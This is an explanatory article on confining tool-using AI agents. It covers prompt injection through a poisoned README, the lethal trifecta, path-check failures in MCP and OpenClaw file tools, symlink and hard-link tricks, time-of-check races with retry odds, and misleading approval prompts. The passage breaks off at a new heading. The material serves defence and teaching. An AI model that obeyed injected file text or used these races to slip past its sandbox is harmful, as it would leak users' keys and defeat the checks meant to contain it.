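# Sandboxing tool-using AI agents: file access controls and side-channel leakage

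## What does it mean to confine an AI agent that uses tools?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. When summarising some code, for example, it can list a folder, open files, run programs and contact websites, using the result of each step to choose the next. Many agents run on their user's computer, alongside the user's documents, passwords and keys. A sandbox limits what a process can read, write, run or contact, and something outside the model enforces those limits. Confining an agent means setting the limits tightly enough that it can do little harm even when it is following someone else's instructions instead of its user's.

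In the early 1970s, operating system designers asked how to run an untrusted program on a machine that held data they cared about, and most of the vocabulary of confinement comes from them. AI agents add a new difficulty, because a sentence in a file they open can change their behaviour halfway through a task.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer, Ana, has downloaded a repository (a project's folder of code and documents) into `/home/ana/project` and asks an agent to summarise it. That directory is the agent's workspace, where she means it to work. The private key she uses to log in to her employer's servers is on the same disk, in `/home/ana/.ssh`.

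The model only produces text, so it cannot open anything itself. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the loop between the two in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The harness puts its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and Ana's message into one list and passes it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to read the file called README. The harness parses the request, carries it out, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

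The harness normally runs under Ana's own account, so it can open whatever she can, including the key. The attacks that Underhill (2026) described in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* rely on this access. Hidden instructions in a code-hosting service steer the agent to sensitive data, which it can read with the developer's permissions. It matters as much that Ana's request, the harness's safety instructions and the text of the README all reach the model in a single sequence. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in that sequence works only through the model, so later text can override it.

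### Names, files and the kernel

A file is stored data. A path, such as `/home/ana/project/README`, is a name that locates a file by listing the directories that lead to it. Several paths can lead to the same file. A symbolic link redirects to another path, so a name inside Ana's project can lead to `/home/ana/.ssh`. A hard link is a second name for the same stored file, and nothing marks either name as the original. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a handle that keeps referring to that file even if someone later renames it or puts something else under the old name.

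The kernel, the core of the operating system, hands out descriptors and controls the disk, the memory and the network. Other programs request access to these through system calls. When Ana's agent reads the README, the model emits a tool call, which the harness can reject. The harness then makes system calls, which the kernel can also reject. By default, the kernel checks only whether Ana's account may open the file. If the tool call runs a program, that program makes its own system calls, which never pass through the harness.

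### A poisoned README

Now suppose the README contains instructions for any AI system that opens it to find the private key and send it to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text in a file, web page or tool result makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Ana's request was harmless and she did nothing careless. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes as a command input that it should have treated as data.

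The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into something it should refuse, because in prompt injection the user is the victim. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), calls Ana's case *indirect* injection because the attacker supplies the material and never speaks to the agent. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw of mid-2025 through which an infected email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Researchers have also collected SSH keys from a test machine after one click on a file in a rigged project, according to Help Net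 Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and* (2026).

The reported rates at which models obey injected text have fallen quickly. Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to their target got through eight different defences about half the time, but the models tested are now old. By August 2026, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* was quoting a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to attack its coding agent in "auto mode", where software approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

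That is a real improvement, but it would still be a poor foundation for a sandbox. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 72 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, assuming the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will write. Willison asks for independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions fetch a malicious package. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had already made the general point that teams trying to break into a system reveal flaws if they succeed, but leave its security unknown if they fail.

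Asking Ana to approve each step does not solve the problem. In another Anthropic test that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89%, which is far better but still lets through about one in nine.

A sandbox designer assumes the worst case, that the model is already compromised and will make whatever tool calls the author of a README in the repository would choose. This is usually false, but a boundary that holds under this assumption will hold however often the model is compromised. The designer also assumes that the attacker controls the model's output and the repository's contents, including any links, but not the kernel or, initially, the harness's code.

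An alternative is to redesign the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable safety guarantees, so they propose restricted ones. In one pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted text. This would help Ana, since a plan to read some files and write a summary has no step for sending email. But an injection can still change the inputs to the planned calls, including file paths, and an agent that has to find and fix a bug can hardly list its commands in advance. The paper recommends sandboxing every agent, alongside these patterns.

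### What the attacker needs

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Ana's agent meets all three conditions because it has the key, the README and a network connection. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft.

Untrusted content is the hardest to give up, because the agent has to read the repository to do its job. That leaves restricting its access to files or the network. Willison generally prefers to cut off outgoing communication, and describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, as a direct attempt to do so. The mode limits outbound requests, but OpenAI says it does not keep injections out of the material that ChatGPT processes. The trifecta only addresses data theft. An injected agent with no access to secrets or the network can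 still delete or quietly alter Ana's code, so a sandbox has to limit writing as well.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the oldest careful statement of Ana's difficulty. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program that someone else owns. Even if the service can reach only the data it needs, it can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, but a leak usually doesn't. The confinement problem is to constrain any program so that it cannot leak data. Lampson did not require the program to still work under the constraint.

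Ana is the customer, the agent is the service, and the README's author takes the owner's place. Lampson identified three classes of channels through which a service can leak data.

- *Storage channels* are places that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. A temporary file was one of his examples. For Ana it might be a file that the agent leaves in the project and that she later publishes with the rest.
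- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the service, in which a dishonest program could encode data. Ana's agent has the summary, any permitted web request, and the messages to the company that runs the model.
- *Covert channels* are not meant for communication at all. A program can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can measure the slowdown.

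Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, is sufficient, but Lampson conceded that it is quite impractical. His next rule is that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too, which for an agent covers every script in the repository. He also assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls. Many agents now keep memory by design. Those that Pirch and colleagues examine load long-term memory into the context of new tasks, so a secret from one session can surface in the next.

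For channels that the system cannot close, Lampson suggested capping the data rate as an easier compromise. A cap protects a large database far better than it protects Ana, because an SSH key of the common Ed25519 type rests on 256 secret bits, which would leak in under five minutes at one bit per second.

A related term, side channel, means information that leaks through how a system behaves, such as its timing or the state of a cache, and not through its intended output. The difference from a covert channel lies in the sender. Someone who times the traffic from Ana's machine may learn roughly what her agent is doing, though nobody is trying to tell them; that is a side channel. A covert channel has a cooperating sender who shapes the signal on purpose. (Later writers often count storage channels as covert too.)

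An injected agent can act as the missing sender. If it can influence some behaviour of the sandbox that an observer can measure, it can vary that behaviour deliberately to transmit data of its choice. Noise is a weak defence, because suitable coding gets the data through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero; Lampson credited the example to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. So a side channel that would reveal next to nothing by accident can carry a whole key once the agent cooperates. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of properly working software, exploited by a hostile program planted on the system. In Ana's case, the attacker needs only a paragraph of text instead of a planted program.

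Shared components are the natural place to look for these routes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 paper behind many of the field's design rules, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information to pass between them.

### Controlling each access

Confining a program also requires limiting what it reads. Lampson could assume designers already knew how to do this well enough, but for agents these limits still fail regularly.

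Anderson had set out what confinement requires. His panel was worried about malicious users who already have legitimate accounts, because a wall around the system does not stop them. A compromised agent is in the same position. The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what is authorised. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested. Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that limit switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

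Saltzer and Schroeder turned similar demands into principles that apply to Ana's case almost unchanged. *Complete mediation* means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. *Least privilege* means that a program should hold only the privileges its job needs, and a summary needs read access to `/home/ana/project` and very little else. They also wanted access to be denied unless it is explicitly permitted. A list of forbidden places that names `/home/ana/.ssh` will miss the cloud password in some folder nobody thought of, whereas a list of permitted places blocks every folder it leaves out.

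Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the harness to a kernel and tools to system calls. Hardware separates a real kernel from the programs it controls, but agent software often lacks an equivalent separation. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed the input.

Designers have three places to put the check on a file.

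- *Check-before-access* tests the requested name and then performs the access as a separate step. The harness might confirm that a path begins with `/home/ana/project` and only then open it. The interval leaves room for a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, in which something changes between the check and the action it was meant to protect.
- *Check-after-access* performs the access first and tests what it reached before releasing or keeping the result.
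- *Confine-during-access* gives both jobs to one component, which enforces the limit as part of the same operation, as a kernel sandbox does when it refuses to open a file outside the workspace.

The placement matters because a symbolic link in Ana's project can point to her private key. The link's path begins with `/home/ana/project`, so it passes a check of the path's text alone, even though it opens a file outside the project.

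## Why is checking a path before opening it not enough?

Better checks catch other disguised paths besides the link to Ana's key. But even if a check is faultless, an attacker who can change the workspace between the check and the opening can still reach the key.

### Comparing names as text

The simplest check tests whether the requested path begins with `/home/ana/project`. It rejects `/home/ana/.ssh` but accepts `/home/ana/project-payroll`, a separate directory whose name starts with the same characters.

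Anthropic shipped this mistake in its Filesystem MCP server, a program that lets a model read and write files in directories the user has listed. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) Beber reports in *EscapeRoute* finding the flaw on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. The flaw could expose files without any attacker. In an example from Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, by a second researcher who had found the flaw, a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` also exposes the neighbouring `data-archived` folder. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), recommends upgrading to version 2025.7.1. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, the new check looks for a path separator after the allowed name, so `project` no longer matches `project-payroll`.

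A path can also leave the project directory through "..", which means the parent directory. For example, `/home/ana/project/../.ssh` starts with the project's path but leads to the directory that holds Ana's SSH keys. The usual fix is to remove each ".." along with the directory name before it, then check the resulting path. This works for plain directories, but it can give the wrong answer when the path contains a symbolic link. If `project/docs` links to a directory elsewhere, the check treats `project/docs/..` as `project`, while the kernel goes to the parent of the link's target, so the tool approves one location and opens another.

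Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* mentions other ambiguities in path text, such as URL encoding, Unicode variants and separators that differ between platforms. Macs and Windows machines also ignore letter case by default, so they treat `.ssh` and `.SSH` as the same directory. If `.ssh` is on a list of forbidden paths, a case-sensitive check will miss `.SSH`. With a list of permitted paths, the same mismatch only makes the tool refuse a file it should have opened. Ignoring case everywhere isn't safe either, because on most Linux systems `/home/ana/Project` and `/home/ana/project` are different directories.

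### Resolving the path before comparing

A stronger check uses the standard function `realpath`, which follows every symbolic link and every ".." in the path and returns the final location. If `project/notes.txt` is a symbolic link to Ana's private key, `realpath` returns a path inside `/home/ana/.ssh`, and the check correctly rejects it.

The Filesystem MCP server called `realpath`, but a symbolic link still got past its check. Beber traces the failure to an error handler. A tool that creates files has to accept paths that don't exist yet, and `realpath` fails on those, so the server caught the error and checked the parent directory instead. But the server also refused links that led outside the allowed directories by raising an error in the same block, so the same handler caught the refusal. It then checked the directory containing the link, which was allowed, and approved the original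 path.

Beber used this to read and write files well outside the permitted directories, and to run a program by writing a file that macOS acts on at login. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers this second flaw, which the July release also fixed.

Complete mediation also requires a tool to apply the check on every route to a file. In September, Eve (2026) reported in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* that another file server for agents resolved the path when the model asked to read a file directly, but its search tool checked only the directory where the search began. A direct read through a link leading outside the allowed directory failed, but a search for text in the same file returned its contents. Eve is an automated researcher, and the maintainer had not replied when the report appeared, but Eve built and ran the server to confirm the result. Eve also reported that Anthropic's server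 now re-checks each entry during a search.

A `realpath` check doesn't catch hard links, even when the tool calls it everywhere and handles the result correctly. If `project/notes.txt` is a second name for the file that holds Ana's key, there is no symbolic link to follow. `realpath` returns `project/notes.txt`, which is in the workspace, so the check passes.

Git does not record hard links, so cloning a repository cannot plant one. But an earlier session with fewer restrictions might have left one in the workspace, and some package managers, such as pnpm, can use hard links to share one stored copy of a library between projects. If an agent edits that library in Ana's workspace, it may also change it in her other projects.

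The operating system counts a file's names, or hard links, so a tool could refuse to open any file with more than one. In *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, Chari, Halevi and Venema describe a mail system, Postfix, that does this in its delivery directory. They reject it as a general rule because some programs legitimately use hard links, and because anyone able to add a second name to a file could then stop everyone from opening it. They also argue that such defences don't belong in individual applications, since most application writers don't know about the problem. The case of the MCP servers, about fifteen years later, suggests that this concern was justified.

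### The race

Suppose Ana's file tool avoids all of these mistakes. Her harness runs programs in a sandbox limited to `/home/ana/project`, but the file tool runs outside the sandbox with her full permissions and relies on its own check. The poisoned README has led the agent to start a background script. The script cannot open the key, but it can rename and replace files and directories in the workspace.

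| Time | File tool, outside the sandbox | Script, inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves `project/notes.txt` and finds an ordinary file | |
| 2 | Compares the location with the workspace and approves it | |
| 3 | | Replaces `notes.txt` with a symbolic link to Ana's key |
| 4 | Opens `project/notes.txt`; the kernel follows the link | |
| 5 | Returns the key's contents to the model | |

The check was correct at time 1, but by time 4 the same name led to a different file. Opening the resolved path instead of the one the model requested doesn't help, because the resolved path is also a name and the script can change which file it leads to.

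In *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) trace the problem to a basic feature of file systems: the link between a name and a file can change at any moment. Some systems let a program open a file only if it is not a symbolic link, but this protects only the last component of the path, so the script could leave `notes.txt` alone and swap the directory above it.

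Engineers have known about such races since at least 1974, the date of the definition that Tsafrir and colleagues quote. One of their standard examples is a mail server that checks that a user's inbox is not a link and then appends a message to it. If the user swaps the inbox for a link between those steps, the server writes the message into a system file that the user isn't allowed to change. Tsafrir and colleagues counted 462 reports of symbolic-link attacks in the US National Vulnerability Database for 1998 to 2007, in software that included Firefox, OpenOffice and OpenSSL.

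### Repetition favours the attacker

The script in the table has to act between times 2 and 4, which may be a tiny fraction of a second apart. It will usually miss, but it can try again.

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 500, this is about 0.993.

A failed attempt does the attacker little harm. The tool either returns the harmless file or refuses the request, and an agent that works in a loop can keep requesting the same file. Making the check faster lowers p, but the attacker can raise n to match. At p = 0.0001, 500 attempts give only about a 5% chance of success, while 30,000 bring it back to 95%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A harness that limited or reported repeated requests for one file would keep n low, which seems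 worth doing, though it does not remove the race.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their chat, mail and calendar. It ran sandboxed sessions in a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine, but carried out their file operations outside it, on the host. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026) describes how the host checked each component of a path for symbolic links and then opened the path as a separate step. The researchers requested one file repeatedly while a program in the container kept swapping it with a link. About a quarter of attempts got past the check. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 94%.

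Snyk found that the attack worked even in sessions whose settings gave the agent read-only access to the workspace or none at all. Its researchers decided against adding more checks, which can shorten the attacker's window but not eliminate it.

### Can a program win by checking more often?

Drew Dean and Alan Hu had already proposed a more careful version of that idea in 2004, as Tsafrir and colleagues recount. They wanted to protect programs that run with administrator rights and open files for ordinary users. Such a program first checks whether the user may read the file and then opens it, which leaves the usual gap between the two steps. Their method was to repeat these steps so that an attack would be less likely to succeed.

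In Dean and Hu's scheme, the program repeats the check and the opening K more times, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. To get the secret file opened, an attacker has to make the path lead to a permitted file at every check and to the secret file at every opening. That means winning 2K + 1 races in a row, which happens with probability p^(2K+1) if the chance of winning each race is p. They judged K = 7 to be enough. With p = 0.01, the chance of winning all fifteen races is 10^−30. They also put short random delays between the steps so that the attacker could not learn the timing.

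The argument depends on p being well below 1. In 2005 Nikita Borisov and others showed that an attacker could push it close to 1 by giving the program a path that ran through a huge number of nested directories and symbolic links. Resolving the path could mean loading some 300 megabytes of directory data from disk, which gave the attacker plenty of time to act. The attacker could also tell when each step had begun, because the system records when a link was last used, so random delays did not help. When the defenders' steps came in random order, Borisov and his colleagues used other system information to work out the order. Hu conceded that they had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

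In response, Tsafrir and colleagues wrote a program that checks each component of a path K times before moving to the next, instead of resolving the whole path K times. A long path therefore no longer increases the time between two checks of the same component. When the program meets a symbolic link, it reads the destination and checks that path in the same way. They estimated that an attacker perfectly synchronized with the program would need between tens and millions of years to beat it at K = 9, but Cai and others reported in 2009 that they had broken this probabilistic version. The 2008 paper by Tsafrir and colleagues also offers a deterministic version, which resolves the path inside the program and does not depend on chance.

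The probability p that an attack succeeds depends on the workspace as well as the agent's file tool. The attacker controls the workspace's contents, including how deep its directories go and where its links lead, and can therefore influence how long each check takes. A low success rate in the developer's own tests is weak evidence of the rate under attack.

### The OpenClaw races of 2026

OpenClaw had the same kind of flaw in another component a few months later. It can run its sandboxes in OpenShell, and code on the host passes file operations between the two. GitHub's *GHSA-WPPJ-C6MR-83JJ* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44112, describes how swapping in a symbolic link at the right moment could redirect a write outside the directory meant to contain it. GitHub's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) covers the matching race on reads, CVE-2026-44113, which could return the contents of outside files.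 Both flaws affected versions up to 2026.4.21 and were fixed in 2026.4.22.

The read race would give the attacker Ana's private key. The write race could be worse, since a file written to the right place can change what her machine runs or who may log in to it.

Ratings of these flaws differ. Cyera, which found them, scores the write race at 9.6 out of 10 (critical) in *Claw Chain* (2026). GitHub rates both flaws as moderate and the attack as complex to carry out. That complexity rating is fair for a single attempt, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is steering an agent that can retry, and Cyera lists prompt injection among the ways to start the attack. Neither advisory gives a success rate, and Snyk's figure of a quarter is for the earlier race. Cyera also cites counts of roughly 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet, but it is unclear from these counts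 how many used OpenShell.

### Approval is also a check on a name

Many coding agents ask the user before they change a file. The user sees a path and decides, and the harness then acts on that path. An approval prompt is therefore a check before access, made by a person.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, shows how a path check can fail. The researchers built a repository in which an apparent settings file was a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere in the user's home directory, and the README asked for a change to the settings. They tested six coding assistants and found some version of the problem in all of them. The attack didn't need a race between the check and the open, because the link was there from the start.

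Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the link's name in the approval prompt but applied the approved edit to the file the link pointed to. Anthropic's Claude Code did the same, even though the model had identified the real target in its reasoning. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer wrote the change to disk first, then offered a way to undo it. Augment made the change without asking.

AWS, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but announced no fix by the time Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, saying the user had chosen to trust the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file.

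Wiz seems to me to have the better of this, at least for a prompt that a vendor presents as a safeguard.

Ana can reasonably answer for what she approves only if she can see what it is. Anthropic's position in practice is also closer to Wiz's than its first reply suggests. It later told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report arrived. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for its finding, and the published accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

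Wiz recommends that tools resolve links before showing the prompt, warn when the real target lies outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. These measures would stop the attack Wiz describes, but not a race in which a script in the workspace changes where the path leads while the user reads the prompt. Reading may take several seconds, so if the harness opens the path by name after the user approves, the attacker has far more time to make the change than an automatic check would allow.

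### Races between tool calls

The gap can also open between two of the agent's own steps. Suppose the agent reads a setup script, judges it harmless, and runs it in its next tool call. The model's judgement is the check and running the script is the use, and the model may spend seconds thinking in between.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured how common this pattern is in AgentDojo, an existing test suite in which agents handle tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They excluded the prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call, which left 66 of the 97 tasks. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and marked it as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed that it had not changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, meaning that a race was possible. They did not carry out any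 attacks.

They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the model:

- *Rewriting the prompt.* Software rephrased the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable.
- *Monitoring the sequence of calls.* GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then watched for those pairs and halted the agent when one came up. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences, but only 14% in the plans that the agent itself produced. (The abstract calls the 25% "detection accuracy", but it is the share of vulnerable cases caught.)
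- *Fusing tools.* Two risky calls became a single tool that ran them back to back, without a pause for the model to think. In the Slack environment the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight runs to five, which is too few to say much about the size of the effect. The 12% also seems inconsistent with 55 of the 66 plans being vulnerable, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

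Fusing tools had by far the largest effect and comes closest to a real fix. The paper describes the fused calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between them, but a gap of 0.07 seconds remains, and a program can rename a file in much less time than that. If the attacker's chance per attempt shrinks in proportion to the gap, the attacker needs about 24 times as many attempts for the same odds, and a script can make that many.

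Agents that operate a web browser face the same limit. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents and found race conditions across them. In one example from a real news site, an advertisement loads over the spot where the agent has decided to click. Their defence monitors the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if something relevant has changed. This cuts the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to around a tenth of a second. They explain that the gap cannot reach zero because browsers give outside programs no way to do both in a single step.

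A file descriptor is a stable reference to an open file, so a tool can open a file first and then check what it opened.

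## What goes wrong when the check comes after the access?

Opening a file and then checking the descriptor protects the contents of files the agent should not read. But opening a file can itself have effects, and a later refusal does not reverse them. A harness can also apply this approach to a whole action, letting it run and then reviewing the outcome. In both cases, the check protects only against effects that the harness can still withhold or undo.

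### Opening first, then verifying

Suppose Ana's file tool, which runs outside the sandbox, now opens `project/notes.txt` before it checks anything. The kernel returns a file descriptor, which the tool uses to get the object's type, number of names and location from the kernel. If the location is inside the workspace, the tool reads from that same descriptor. Otherwise it closes the descriptor and returns an error.

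Swapping the file for a link no longer helps the hostile script. If the script swaps them before the file is opened, the descriptor refers to Ana's key and the check catches it. If the script swaps them afterwards, the descriptor still refers to the harmless notes, as documented in *open(2)*, the Linux manual page on opening files. The kernel looks up the name only once, so the check and the read always apply to the same file.

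This works only if the tool asks about the descriptor and does not look up the name again. If it resolved `project/notes.txt` a second time, the script would get another chance to change which file the name leads to. On Linux, a process can find its own open files under `/proc/self/fd`. In *The trouble with symbolic links*, ma4ris5 (2022), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, gives an example in which a program opens `/bin`, receives descriptor 3, and resolves `/proc/self/fd/3` to `/usr/bin`.

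OpenClaw adopted this order when it fixed the read race in its OpenShell bridge. According to GitHub, the code opens the file, checks the descriptor against the real location of the permitted directory, and only then returns any bytes. If the platform cannot report a descriptor's path, the code checks each parent directory.

A hard link in the workspace still passes this check, as it passed `realpath`, unless the tool refuses every file with more than one name. OpenClaw's file-handling library, fs-safe, can refuse such files, but OpenClaw advises developers to treat this as an extra layer of defence because it depends on what the platform reports. A descriptor also doesn't freeze the file's contents, so another program can overwrite the file while the tool is reading it.

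### What opening has already done

Suppose the tool opens a file, finds that it is outside the workspace and closes it without reading it. The contents never reach the model, but opening the file may already have had side effects.

A named pipe is a file system entry through which two programs exchange data. A program that opens one normally waits until another program opens the other end. The script can put a pipe in the workspace under an ordinary file name, and the tool will then hang when it opens the pipe, before it reaches its check. A non-blocking open prevents this for reads. According to OpenClaw's *Secure file operations*, its safe reads now always use non-blocking opens where the platform allows, even if the calling code asks for a blocking one.

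Other file names lead to devices. Opening a Linux watchdog device, for example, starts a timer that restarts the machine unless a program keeps resetting the timer. Ana's account would not normally have permission to open the device, but a harness running as administrator would. *openat2(2)*, the manual page for a newer Linux call that opens files, warns that opening certain links under `/proc` can attach a process to a terminal.

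A path can also lead to another computer. Linux can be set up to mount a remote file system when a program first uses its directory, so the machine may contact the server before the tool has checked anything. On Windows, a path can name a server and a shared folder directly. Vulners' *PT-2026-49575* concerns launch-editor, a package that opened such paths without restriction. Windows then tries to log in to the server, which gives an attacker running it a hash of the user's password. The attacker can then try to recover the password by guessing.

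An agent's file tool could do the same. In *AI Development Plugin Security Risks*, the security firm VerSprite examined a coding assistant whose file-reading tool needed no confirmation from the user, and asked it to read from a network share. Sometimes the assistant reported that it could not find the file, and sometimes it tried to run a command, which did need approval. A "not found" message does not rule out contact with the server, because a computer may have to contact the server to learn that a file is missing.

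The defence here has to come before the access. OpenClaw rejects a path that names a foreign server before looking it up, even if the path might have led back into the workspace. Comparing paths as text is a poor way to find out where they lead, but it works reasonably well for catching dangerous names. A link inside the workspace can also point to a remote share, so the tool has to inspect a link's target before following it.

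On Linux, a program can avoid most of these effects with the `O_PATH` flag, which gives it a descriptor that marks a location without opening the file there.

| Effect | Ordinary opening | Opening with `O_PATH` |
|---|---|---|
| Empties an existing file | If the program requests it | No, the kernel ignores the request |
| Creates a missing file | If the program requests it | No, the kernel ignores the request |
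| Waits on a named pipe | Yes, unless non-blocking | No |
| Activates a device | Possibly | No |
| Mounts a file system, perhaps a remote one | Yes, at an automatic mount point | Not if the mount point is the end of the path, but possibly if it comes earlier |
| Changes the file's access time | No, reading does this | No |
| Loads data into memory | Directory entries and file details; contents follow on reading | Directory entries and file details |

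The tool can use the `O_PATH` descriptor to check the file's type and location. If the file is acceptable, the tool opens it for reading or writing through the descriptor's entry in `/proc/self/fd`, which leads to the same file without another lookup of the original name. The tool rejects pipes, devices and files outside the sandbox before this second open.

A lookup with `O_PATH` still leaves traces that can reveal something about files the tool refused to read. The kernel walks through the directories and follows links on the way, which can update a link's own access time and leaves directory data in memory. Windows has no `O_PATH`, so the flag doesn't help with the password hash either.

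### OpenClaw's repair for writes

The weakness of open-then-verify is clearest when a tool writes files. In early 2026, OpenClaw's function for writing inside a permitted directory checked the opened file before putting any data in it. But opening the file created it if it was missing and emptied it if it existed, so any damage happened before the check. If the script swapped a directory for a link at the right moment, the tool would erase Ana's private key before refusing to write to it.

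GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026), dated 2 March, rates the flaw as high severity and gives 2026.3.1 as the fixed version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25136* (2026) attributes the damage to side effects that occurred before the final check of the boundary. The repair, in OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden root-scoped writes against symlink races*, changes the order:

1. Open an existing file for writing without emptying it, and fail if the last part of the path is a symbolic link.
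2. If there is no such file, create one in exclusive mode, which fails if anything already has that name, including a link.
3. Compare the opened file's identity with the file that the path now leads to, and check that its real location is inside the permitted directory.
4. Only then empty the file and write the new contents.
5. If the check fails on a file that the tool has just created, delete it.

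Two new tests force the swap at a chosen moment, so they don't depend on winning a race. In one, the path leads through a link named `slot`, which the test redirects to an outside directory just as the tool resolves the path. The write must fail, and the outside file must still contain its original 4,096 characters. The other test redirects `slot` just before the tool opens a file that does not exist yet. The tool creates the file in the wrong place, detects the error, and has to remove the file. These tests are better evidence than a few thousand randomly timed attempts, though each covers only one ordering of events.

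The repair prevents the erasure, but it can only delete a newly created file afterwards. For a moment, an empty file exists outside the workspace, and some programs change their behaviour when a file with a certain name is present. The cleanup is also not guaranteed. It deletes the file by name, ignores a failed deletion, and does nothing if the tool stopped before working out the file's real location.

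Step 3 also has a weakness, because it resolves the path again instead of using the descriptor to find the open file's location. An attacker who changed the path several times at the right moments could in principle make the comparison succeed, as Borisov did against Dean and Hu's repeated checks. That would be far harder than winning a single race, and the advisories do not report anyone doing it.

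Emptying a file and then writing to it also risks losing the old contents if the write fails halfway. OpenClaw fixed this by writing the new contents to a temporary file in the same directory and renaming it over the old file, so the old version survives until the new one is complete. The tool then opens the result and checks it again.

One of the tests for this version adds a second name for the file immediately after the rename, before that last check. The tool detects the hard link and reports an error, but the test also confirms that the second name already holds the new contents. The error therefore doesn't mean that nothing changed, but an agent that received it might try the write again or tell Ana that her file was untouched. OpenClaw's current documentation describes the same limit for moving files, where a failed identity check can come after the move has taken effect.

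Writing the new contents to a temporary file first also gives the attacker another file to redirect. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), dated 13 March, describes a related flaw in OpenClaw's sandbox bridge. The bridge checked the destination but did not tie the temporary file to a verified parent directory, so swapping the parent directory could place that file outside the writable area before the guarded final step.

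OpenClaw has since moved some of its checks into the kernel. On Linux, its library now uses system calls that enforce limits as they run, and it holds on to a verified parent directory when writing. The project still describes the library as a guardrail for trusted code that handles untrusted paths, and it recommends separate accounts, separate machines or a sandbox to protect against a hostile local user.

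CleverThis' *feat(agents): symlink-safe sandbox file access closing TOCTOU window* (2026) takes a different approach for another agent framework. Its developers considered opening the file and then verifying it, but chose instead to open one directory at a time and refuse links at each step. If a link has been swapped in, the tool stops before it reaches the outside file, so there is nothing to clean up.

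### Filtering what a search returns

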